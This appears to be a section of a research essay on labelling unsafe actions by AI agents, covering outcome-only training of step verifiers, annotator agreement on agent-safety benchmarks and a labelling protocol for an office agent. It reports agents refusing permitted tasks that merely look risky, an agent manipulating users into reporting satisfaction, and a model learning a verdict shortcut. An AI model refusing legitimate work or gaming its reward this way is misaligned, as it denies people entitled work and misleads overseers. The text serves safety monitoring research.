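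### Step judgements from outcome labels alone

A model that already has some mathematical ability may learn to find faulty steps without being trained on step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) train a model to read a solution, write out its reasoning, label every step and then give a verdict on the whole solution. The reward depends only on the verdict. If checking the steps helps the model reach the right verdict, training should reinforce the checking.

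They support this with a bound from information theory. Let Y be the true step labels, D the true outcome, R the model's internal representation of the solution before it starts reasoning, and Z the reasoning it writes. H measures uncertainty and I measures shared information, both in bits. If the model's verdict is wrong with probability Pₑ, then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R),

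where H_b(Pₑ) is the uncertainty of an event with probability Pₑ. The left side is the information about the step labels that the written reasoning adds.

Suppose right and wrong solutions are equally common and look alike to the model at first, so H(D | R) is 1 bit. If the verdict is wrong 10 per cent of the time, H_b(Pₑ) is 0.47 bits. If the step labels fully determine the outcome, the last term is 0, and the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps.

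The guarantee weakens under three conditions:

- **The model can guess the outcome at first sight.** If it is already 90 per cent sure about every solution, H(D | R) falls to 0.47 and the bound in the example falls to 0.
- **Training doesn't make the verdicts accurate.** At an error rate of 50 per cent, H_b(Pₑ) is 1 and the bound is again 0.
- **The step labels don't settle the outcome.** An agent can fail because it gave up early or never looked for some evidence, although none of the steps it took was clearly wrong.

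Fan and colleagues add that a weak base model may not be able to put useful information into sound step-by-step reasoning.

The bound can never exceed 1 bit, because the outcome is either right or wrong. The model needs log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, to locate the first mistake in a ten-step solution when each step and "no mistake" are equally likely. Reasoning that established only that there was a mistake somewhere would satisfy the bound. The knowledge of where the mistake is has to come largely from what the model learned about mathematics before this training.

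The experiments fit this explanation. Training improved the model's step-finding score by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning, but by only 0.7 points when it gave only labels. A weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, got better at verdicts while its ability to find faulty steps peaked early and then declined, probably because it had learned a shortcut to the verdict.

The table shows two models' scores, out of 100, on two tests. ProcessBench, a mathematics test, scores how well a model finds the first wrong step or recognises that there is none. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) contains runs of tool-using agents, and its score is the share of runs in which the model handles the first error correctly.

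| Model | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | Agent runs, before | Agent runs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 | 77.7 | 42.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.3 | 85.2 | 43.7 | 49.1 |

The gains in mathematics are impressive for training on only 3,200 labelled solutions. Two earlier methods that also used only outcome labels scored below 30 when trained on the same number of solutions. The gains on agent runs are much smaller, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the looser connection between steps and outcomes.

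### Correct reasoning and safe behaviour

For safety, the connection between the outcome and the individual steps can be even looser. An agent that emails a client the right file without redacting it has completed the task, so an outcome label that records success will be positive even though a step was unsafe. Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics is a favourable case, since a wrong step usually spoils the answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the outcome, for instance if an agent manipulates users into reporting satisfaction. The step labels in *AgentProcessBench* don't solve this problem, because they concern the quality of each step, and an effective action can still be unsafe.

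A firm could replace the success label with a human verdict on whether the run was safe. If a run is unsafe exactly when at least one of its steps is unsafe, the steps would determine that verdict. But the model would also need information about what the firm considers unsafe. If every unsafe run contained both a deletion and a request for approval, general knowledge would probably lead the model to identify the deletion as the unsafe step. General knowledge would help much less with a private rule, such as a limit of three emails.

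Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this dependence on local rules in *RePolicy*. They point out that an action may be fine in a personal workspace but need explicit approval in a shared one. Their safety monitor therefore chooses the applicable policy document before it judges a run. They trained it on more than 20,000 runs written by a language model, so its accuracy is not evidence of how well people can label.

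### Human safety labels on agent runs

*OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a data set of 204 runs of phone-operating agents, half of them unsafe, with 2 to 46 steps each. Students with at least a year's experience of Android phones labelled each run safe or unsafe and marked the first unsafe step. Fifty-one of the safe runs are corrected versions of unsafe ones, so a detector can't do well just by flagging suspicious topics.

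Two annotators independently labelled a random fifth of the runs. Their verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, this corresponds to about 89 per cent agreement. Their choices of the first unsafe step differed by 0.41 steps on average.

These figures probably overstate how well people would agree on ordinary runs. Before labelling, annotators removed runs that were incomplete, contained personal information or had no clearly definable unsafe behaviour, which left only about 18 per cent. Annotators may also lack relevant information. Under the guidelines, they evaluate the instruction, the screenshots and the actions, but the screenshots can miss background changes to files that the data set records.

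Agreement on whole runs varies widely in other studies. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, pairs of annotators judged whether the agent had stayed within its stated authority and safety boundaries throughout a run, and they agreed on 128 of 160 runs (80 per cent). In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators were given a safety criterion written for each case and agreed on 210 of 216 runs (97 per cent).

Agreement on smaller units falls between these figures. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts who could see the earlier interaction judged single outputs of phone agents and agreed on 85 per cent of 40 borderline cases. In *AgentProcessBench*, two experts agreed on the quality of 89.1 per cent of steps. The tasks differ too much to compare the units fairly, but the gap between the two sets of whole-run verdicts suggests that a clear criterion may matter more than how much behaviour people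 judge.

The question annotators are asked also matters when the unit they label stays the same. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), annotators scored runs from 0 to 3 for helpfulness and for the risk of the agent's tool calls. They gave identical scores 49.6 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 91.5 per cent for risk. Counting scores one point apart as agreement raises the figure for risk only to 91.7 per cent. Almost all the disagreements about risk were therefore of two or more points, which averaging the scores would conceal.

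People also find it harder to say how an agent went wrong than what harm it did. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students classified 50 unsafe runs. Their answers matched the benchmark's final labels in 80 to 88 per cent of cases for the type of harm, but in only 60 to 72 per cent for how the agent failed.

Small error rates on steps can lead to many wrong labels on runs. Suppose a run is labelled unsafe if any of its steps is marked unsafe. If a labeller wrongly marks 2 per cent of safe steps as unsafe, and the mistakes are independent, then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 per cent, of safe 20-step runs will be labelled unsafe. A person who judges the whole run may dismiss such a false alarm after seeing what happened next.

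### How often step and episode verdicts diverge

We can't tell from the human labels in these data sets how often verdicts on single steps differ from verdicts on whole runs. Sun and colleagues define a run as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step, so their step and run labels agree by definition. *StepSafe* (2026) uses benchmarks with one label per run. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads each run, keeps that label and marks the warning signs and the point of violation, so its step labels are not an independent check on the run's label. For *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), two language models labelled each step, and the researchers settled disagreements. They also checked the whole test set, with 92 per cent agreement among people, but the labels cover only single actions, not complete runs.

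*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) studies runs in which every step looks acceptable but the sequence leaks data. The researchers recorded 357 runs with 2,947 steps. Fixed rules labelled 85 per cent of the steps, based on which tool the agent used and how sensitive the files were, and a language model labelled the rest. The researchers reviewed a sample, but these labels are not human judgements.

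On 72 test runs, another language model judged each step without seeing the earlier ones. It flagged at least one step in 20 of the 38 runs labelled as violations and in 13 of the 34 labelled safe, so it disagreed with the label on 31 runs (43 per cent). When shown the three most recent actions, the model caught two more violations but raised three more false alarms, which brought the disagreements to 32.

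Some of these contradictions may be faults in the labels. The labelling rules have no access to the text of an email, and an agent's recorded exposure to sensitive data never goes down. An agent that reads sensitive data and redacts it before sending an email therefore gets the same verdict as one that sends it unredacted. This may be one reason all 100 runs on research and communication tasks count as violations. The 43 per cent measures disagreement between two automatic methods, and is not an estimate of how often people's step and episode verdicts would differ.

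### Time and accuracy

A firm choosing which unit to label would also want to know how many correct labels people produce per hour. Lightman and colleagues argue that finding the first mistake takes about as much work as judging a whole solution, because a reviewer without an answer key has to look for a mistake either way. Their argument should also apply to safety rules that a run breaks at a definite step, though it isn't based on measured labelling times. Sun and colleagues report 300 hours of manual work for their data set, or about an hour and a half per published run, but they don't separate the time spent on verdicts from the time spent locating unsafe steps.

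There is also little evidence on accuracy, because most of these studies measure whether annotators agree with each other. Lightman and colleagues came closer to measuring accuracy by testing their labellers on 30 solutions that researchers had already marked and admitting only those who matched at least 75 per cent of the researchers' labels. Without such a check, annotators can agree often because they make the same mistakes. Two reviewers who work from an office log without redactions could agree on every run and still miss every breach of rule (2).

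## Designing a labelling protocol

The firm can repair that log once somebody notices that redactions matter. To find such gaps before people start labelling, it can work through five steps:

1. List the candidate rules, including unwanted ones that a learner might pick up.
2. Apply each pair of candidates to the planned question and episodes, and mark the pairs that would get identical labels.
3. For each marked pair, choose the cheapest question or episode on which the two rules differ.
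4. Add episodes that break up actions which always occur together.
5. Test the learned rule on situations that nobody has labelled.

Step 2 would expose the faulty log, in which an acceptable run and a breach look the same.

Drawing up the list takes judgement, but once it exists, steps 2 and 3 are calculations. If the true rule is missing from the list, the firm finds out only when some label contradicts every rule on it. The firm also has to estimate what each question costs. It does not have to distinguish between two rules that allow the same policies wherever the agent will work.

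### Questions for the five rules

The table applies the procedure to the office agent. The counts assume correct labels and the short lists of candidates described below it.

| Rule | Unit | What the labeller sees | Question | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Never delete a backup | One proposed action | The files, whether a backup exists, any approval given | Is this allowed, allowed only with approval, or never allowed? | 2 |
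| (2) Redact between reading and sending | One complete run | Every action in order, and the emails as sent | At which step, if any, did this run become unacceptable? | 1 |
| (3) At most three emails | Openings of one run | The emails so far and their number | If the run ended here, would it be acceptable? | 4 |
| (4) Delete a backup in at most 1 run in 1,000 | A stated rate, then a random sample of runs | The rate, then the file-system log | Would you accept this rate? Did the agent delete a backup? | 3, then 2,995 |
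| (5) Ignore nationality when asking for approval | A matched pair of runs | Both records side by side | May the same agent produce both of these runs? | 1 to find the rule, 2,995 pairs to check a policy |

For rule (1), suppose the firm may forbid deletion either outright or only without approval, and may or may not have the lockdown rule against emailing while a backup is missing, which gives four candidates. If asked whether an unapproved deletion is safe or unsafe, a labeller would answer "unsafe" under all four. A question with three answers distinguishes the two deletion rules, and a second judgement, about an email sent while a backup is missing, shows whether the firm has the lockdown rule. *SAFETY SENTRY* uses a similar scale. Its annotators (language models) choose "ask" when an action is admissible but its intent or target is unclear, and "refuse" when it is unacceptable whatever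 the user intended.

The labeller also needs to know whether to count an action's later consequences. *DreamGuard* (2026), which describes a safety monitor for agents, marks the earliest proposed action that would cause a concrete hazard if executed. It doesn't mark actions that merely look sensitive. Under this rule, a clean-up script that always deletes the backup is unsafe as soon as the agent proposes to run it.

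For rule (2), the rivals are the three from the discussion of event order. One run separates all four rules: "send, read, redact, send, read, send". The first unacceptable step is

- step 6 under rule (2)
- step 4 if no email may ever follow a reading
- step 1 if the agent must redact something before any email
- none if one redaction after the first reading is enough.

A safe-or-unsafe verdict has only two answers, so the firm would need two runs, such as "read, redact, read, send" and "send, read, redact, send".

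For rule (3), suppose the limit is between 0 and 15 emails. A reviewer first judges the start of a run, up to and including the eighth email. Each verdict halves the remaining range, so four verdicts find the limit. Asking the reviewer to mark the first violation would take one judgement, but people may find it hard to say exactly when a number became too large. I don't expect the firm to know in advance which question its reviewers answer more reliably.

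Rule (4) involves two unknowns. To find the highest rate that managers will accept, the firm can offer eight possible limits, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 30,000, and narrow them down with three verdicts. To check the agent's actual rate, it needs the 2,995 clean runs calculated earlier, though a program can read deletions from the log. These runs must be a random sample of ordinary work, excluding runs staged to separate rules, which contain far more deletions than usual.

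For rule (5), one pair in which the agent asks about only one of the two clients distinguishes the rule from having no rule. Other rival rules need their own pairs. For example, if different treatment might be acceptable where sanctions law requires it, one client in a pair has to come from a sanctioned country.

These minimum numbers leave no margin for labellers' mistakes. If each judgement has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, both answers about rule (1) are right 90 per cent of the time. Taking the majority of three answers to each question raises this to 98.6 per cent, but requires six judgements instead of two.

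### Breaking up features that occur together

If an agent always asks before it deletes, the firm cannot tell which of the two actions reviewers object to. Four staged runs would cover every combination: neither action, asking alone, deleting alone, and both.

*AgentBoundary* applies this design to how risky a task looks and whether the agent has permission to do it. In ordinary test sets, tasks that look risky tend to be unauthorised, so "refuse whatever looks risky" fits the labels about as well as "refuse whatever is unauthorised". *AgentBoundary* starts from a harmful task and builds three variants with the same tools and workflow: an ordinary permitted task, a permitted task that looks risky, and a forbidden task that looks routine. Human reviewers checked 2,787 such families of tasks and confirmed the intended contrast between the last two variants in 98.0 per cent of them.

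The added combinations show that a system can fail permitted tasks that look risky, which the usual combinations would miss. GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5 per cent of the routine-looking forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7 per cent of the risky-looking permitted ones. For 16 of the 17 systems tested, the most common failure pattern within a matched family was failing only the permitted task.

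Testing every combination of features soon takes too many runs. Ten features that are each present or absent have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If each feature is acceptable or not regardless of the others, 11 runs are enough, with one for each feature alone and one without any of them. Testing every pair takes another 45. Pairs matter for rules such as "never delete without approval", where approval changes the verdict on deletion. The firm has to judge which features might interact, because the first 11 runs contain no evidence about interactions.

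### Combining kinds of label

Skalse and colleagues' theorem shows that if neither of two label sources is at least as informative as the other, combining them is strictly less ambiguous than using either source alone. This is because each source distinguishes some pair of rules that the other labels identically. A learner with both sources can distinguish both pairs and loses no distinction that either source provides.

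In the office example, labels on single actions separate rule (1) from the lockdown rule but can't reveal rule (5). Verdicts on pairs that differ only in nationality reveal rule (5) but not the lockdown rule. The theorem guarantees that mixing the two kinds of label yields at least one new distinction, but not that the distinction is useful.

Their warning that many sources share the same ambiguity applies to scores and comparisons of complete runs. Neither can rule out the rival scheme that penalises the agent for reading a client file and cancels the penalty if it redacts, so adding comparisons to scores doesn't help.

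Starting a run from a different state can distinguish the two cost schemes. If a run begins with an unredacted file already open and the agent emails it at once, the run costs 1 under the firm's scheme and 0 under the rival. A normal run of "read, redact, send" costs 0 under both. Reviewers comparing the two runs will prefer the normal one under the firm's costs and be indifferent under the rival's. Collecting data in several environments, as Skalse and colleagues advise, is therefore often better than adding another kind of label in the same environment.

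Experiments on mixing kinds of feedback have given inconsistent results. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, in ten control tasks. They trained a reward model on each kind and averaged the predictions. On a simulated runner, HalfCheetah, the average matched the best single kind. On a simulated walker, it did no better than the typical single kind, and sometimes worse. In a preliminary test on the runner, combining any two kinds other than corrections worked better than using either alone, so adding a weak source can make results worse.

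This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns a learner that keeps only the rules consistent with all its data. With averaging, if one model assigns deletion a cost of 1 and another, trained on labels that can't reveal the harm, assigns it 0, the result is 0.5. The experiments also concerned rewards rather than safety rules and used no human labels.

In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026), people say which of two segments of recorded behaviour did the task better and whether each segment was safe. The method, PreSa, trains a policy directly to match the preferences, subject to a condition on the safety labels. It classifies a segment as safe if the policy makes it likely relative to a reference policy, and requires the average probability of a correct classification to be at least δ.

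In driving tasks with real human feedback, PreSa completed more of the task and behaved safely more often than a method that used preferences alone. This supports asking labellers about safety separately from preference. In the other tasks, a program derived the labels from known rewards and costs.

The average in the safety condition could hide rare breaches. If 2 per cent of segments are unsafe, a policy that classifies every segment as safe with near certainty scores about 0.98, which satisfies a δ of 0.9. In the longer 2025 version, Gong and colleagues weight safe and unsafe segments separately in the safety loss, which should reduce the problem. PreSa would also make it harder for a firm to recover its rule, because it produces a policy and no explicit costs to inspect.

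### How far apart to place checks

When a run is long, people might judge the agent's progress at intervals instead of labelling every step. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) analyses this for chains of steps that end in success or failure, such as production lines and mathematical reasoning. In one version, people label the final outcome and every k-th step. They label nearly every step when k = 1, and only the outcome when k equals the length of the run.

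The lower bounds depend on how quickly later steps blur the effects of earlier ones. Suppose a step can have a good or a bad version, and Δ² measures how much the two versions change the distribution of the next state. (The measure is the χ²-divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions.) Let η, between 0 and 1, be the largest share of such a difference that survives one further step. After d steps, at most η^d Δ² remains. To distinguish the versions from what people observe at that point takes at least

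n = (1 − ε)² / (η^d Δ²)

runs, where ε is the sum of the probabilities of the two possible mistakes. With n runs, steps further back than

ln(nΔ² / (1 − ε)²) / ln(1/η)

are therefore out of reach. Emadi calls this distance the *critical horizon*. For η = 0.8, Δ² = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and 1,000 runs, it is about 29 steps.

A check partway through a run reduces the number of steps over which information can be lost before it is checked. If η is the same at every step, evenly spaced checks minimise the longest gap. In the example, a 100-step run needs at least three checks, after steps 25, 50 and 75. If η varies, the firm adds up ln(1/η) step by step and places each check as late as possible before the sum exceeds ln(nΔ²/(1 − ε)²). Checks are then closest together where information is lost fastest. To keep the required number of runs from growing exponentially with the run length H, the number of checks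 has to grow at least in proportion to H/log H.

In a simulated 20-step chain, spacing three checks evenly cut the worst-case error by 40 to 47 per cent compared with three other schedules. Emadi did not test the spacing rule on language models.

### Do these assumptions suit safety violations?

For the office agent, it matters whether a check covers one step or the whole run so far. If people label only every tenth action, they have a 90 per cent chance of missing a single deletion at a random step. If they instead judge the whole run so far every ten steps, they will catch the deletion at the next check. Emadi's rules for placing checks allow checks on the whole run, provided the state being checked includes a record of past violations.

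Many violations are also irreversible. Once the agent has emailed an unredacted file, the run stays unacceptable, so the evidence doesn't fade as it would on a production line that repairs some of its defects. Later violations can still mask the first one. If a run that is still clean has probability p of a violation at each step, η is 1 − p. An η of 0.8 then means the agent breaks a rule on a fifth of its steps. If it breaks one on only 1 per cent of steps, η is 0.99 and the critical horizon in the example grows from 29 steps to 639.

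For such an agent, final verdicts may be enough to clear early actions. A run with a harmless action followed by 100 further steps has a 37 per cent chance of a safe verdict, and one safe verdict clears the action. Seven such runs have a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one. But for the agent with 20 files, where half of the random choices were unsafe, the critical horizon is only nine steps.

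Emadi's bounds also apply only to tests that use only the observed outcomes. Suppose an agent has either a redacted or an unredacted file open, switches between them with probability 0.1 at each step, and passes if it ends with the redacted one. Here η is 0.64. With Δ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, detecting the effect of the starting file after 50 steps takes at least 4 billion outcomes. But from a modest number of complete records, the firm could learn that the agent usually keeps the file it has open and that the verdict depends on which file is open at the end. It could then work out that starting with the redacted file helps, however slightly.

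When the firm has a complete record, repeated halving is a better way to find a violation than evenly spaced checks. In a 100-step run, reviewers can judge the first 50 steps and then keep halving the remaining possibilities. There are 101 possible answers, counting "no violation", so this takes at most seven verdicts. Checks after steps 25, 50, 75 and 100 take four verdicts, but they narrow a violation only to a range of 25 steps.

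Checks during a live run are often meant to prevent harm. If the dangerous actions are known, it makes little sense to space those checks evenly. A check at step 50 can't undo a deletion at step 26, but an approval prompt before every deletion could have stopped it.

### What finer labels cost

Emadi's formula also shows how the labelling effort depends on the number of checks. The table uses the 100-step example with η = 0.8 and counts each check and each final verdict as one judgement.

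| Checks before the end | Longest gap | Runs needed, at least | Judgements, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 steps | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| 3 | 25 steps | 429 | 1,716 |
| 9 | 10 steps | 16 | 160 |
| 19 | 5 steps | 5 | 100 |
| 99 | 1 step | 3 | 300 |

Emadi recommends adding checks only until the longest gap fits within the critical horizon, because further checks save few runs. With 1,000 runs available, that means three checks. Yet by the same formula, 19 checks reduce the minimum number of judgements by a factor of 17. Labelling every step raises the minimum again. These are lower bounds, so they give the firm a reason to try intermediate spacings but don't predict how many judgements each spacing will need. The best spacing also depends on how long each judgement takes, which the firm can measure in a small pilot.

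More labels don't help much if reviewers share the same mistakes. If W judgements each have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as that of

W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ)

independent judgements. Emadi uses this formula for repeated runs, but it applies equally to reviewers. With ρ = 0.2, ten reviewers are worth 3.6 independent ones, and no number of reviewers is worth more than five. Money spent on a fourth reviewer might do more good if it paid for a better log.

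Giving reviewers a written criterion can make them more consistent, as the high agreement in *LPS-Bench* suggests. But if the firm tells reviewers that the limit is three emails, it learns nothing new about the limit from their labels. Written criteria work for checking compliance with a known rule. To discover an unknown rule, the firm has to describe the situation fully without suggesting the answer.

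Reviewers should also be able to say that a case is unclear. The experts in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* could flag ambiguous cases, and they had a separate label for incomplete or malformed actions that did no harm. When the record doesn't show reliably where the hazard began, *DreamGuard* keeps the verdict on the whole run but leaves the run out of its timing scores. Forcing reviewers to pick a step anyway would give the learner a precise label that the record doesn't support.

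Verdicts on the opening steps of a run can be checked against each other. If a reviewer rejects the first 10 steps but accepts the first 20, either at least one verdict is wrong or the rule allows later steps to repair earlier ones. The firm can ask which of these is true before it collects more labels.

Automatic judges could reduce the cost of large samples. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, GPT-5.4 agreed with individual human verdicts 78.1 per cent of the time, almost as often as the paired annotators agreed with each other (80 per cent). A judge at that level may be good enough to choose runs for people to review, but it is far too inaccurate to certify a violation rate of 1 in 1,000.

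### Testing the learned rule

Ordinary runs are a weak test because most candidate rules predict the same labels for them. The firm should also test situations where the remaining candidates predict different labels, or where something about the office has changed. Examples include a backup that was missing before the agent started, a client of a nationality absent from the training pairs, and a second file opened after the first redaction. The firm should write down the rule's predictions before anyone labels these cases, and the labellers shouldn't see those predictions.

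If the firm draws test cases at random from a chosen pool and the rule predicts 59 labels in a row correctly, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that the rule's error rate in that pool is below 5 per cent. The calculation doesn't cover cases outside the pool, so the firm again has to use judgement in deciding what to include.

A wrong prediction may come from a labelling mistake, missing context or a missing candidate rule. If the label stands after a review of the full record, the firm should add a rule that explains it and return to step 2. It will then need new test cases, because it used the old ones to choose the new rule.
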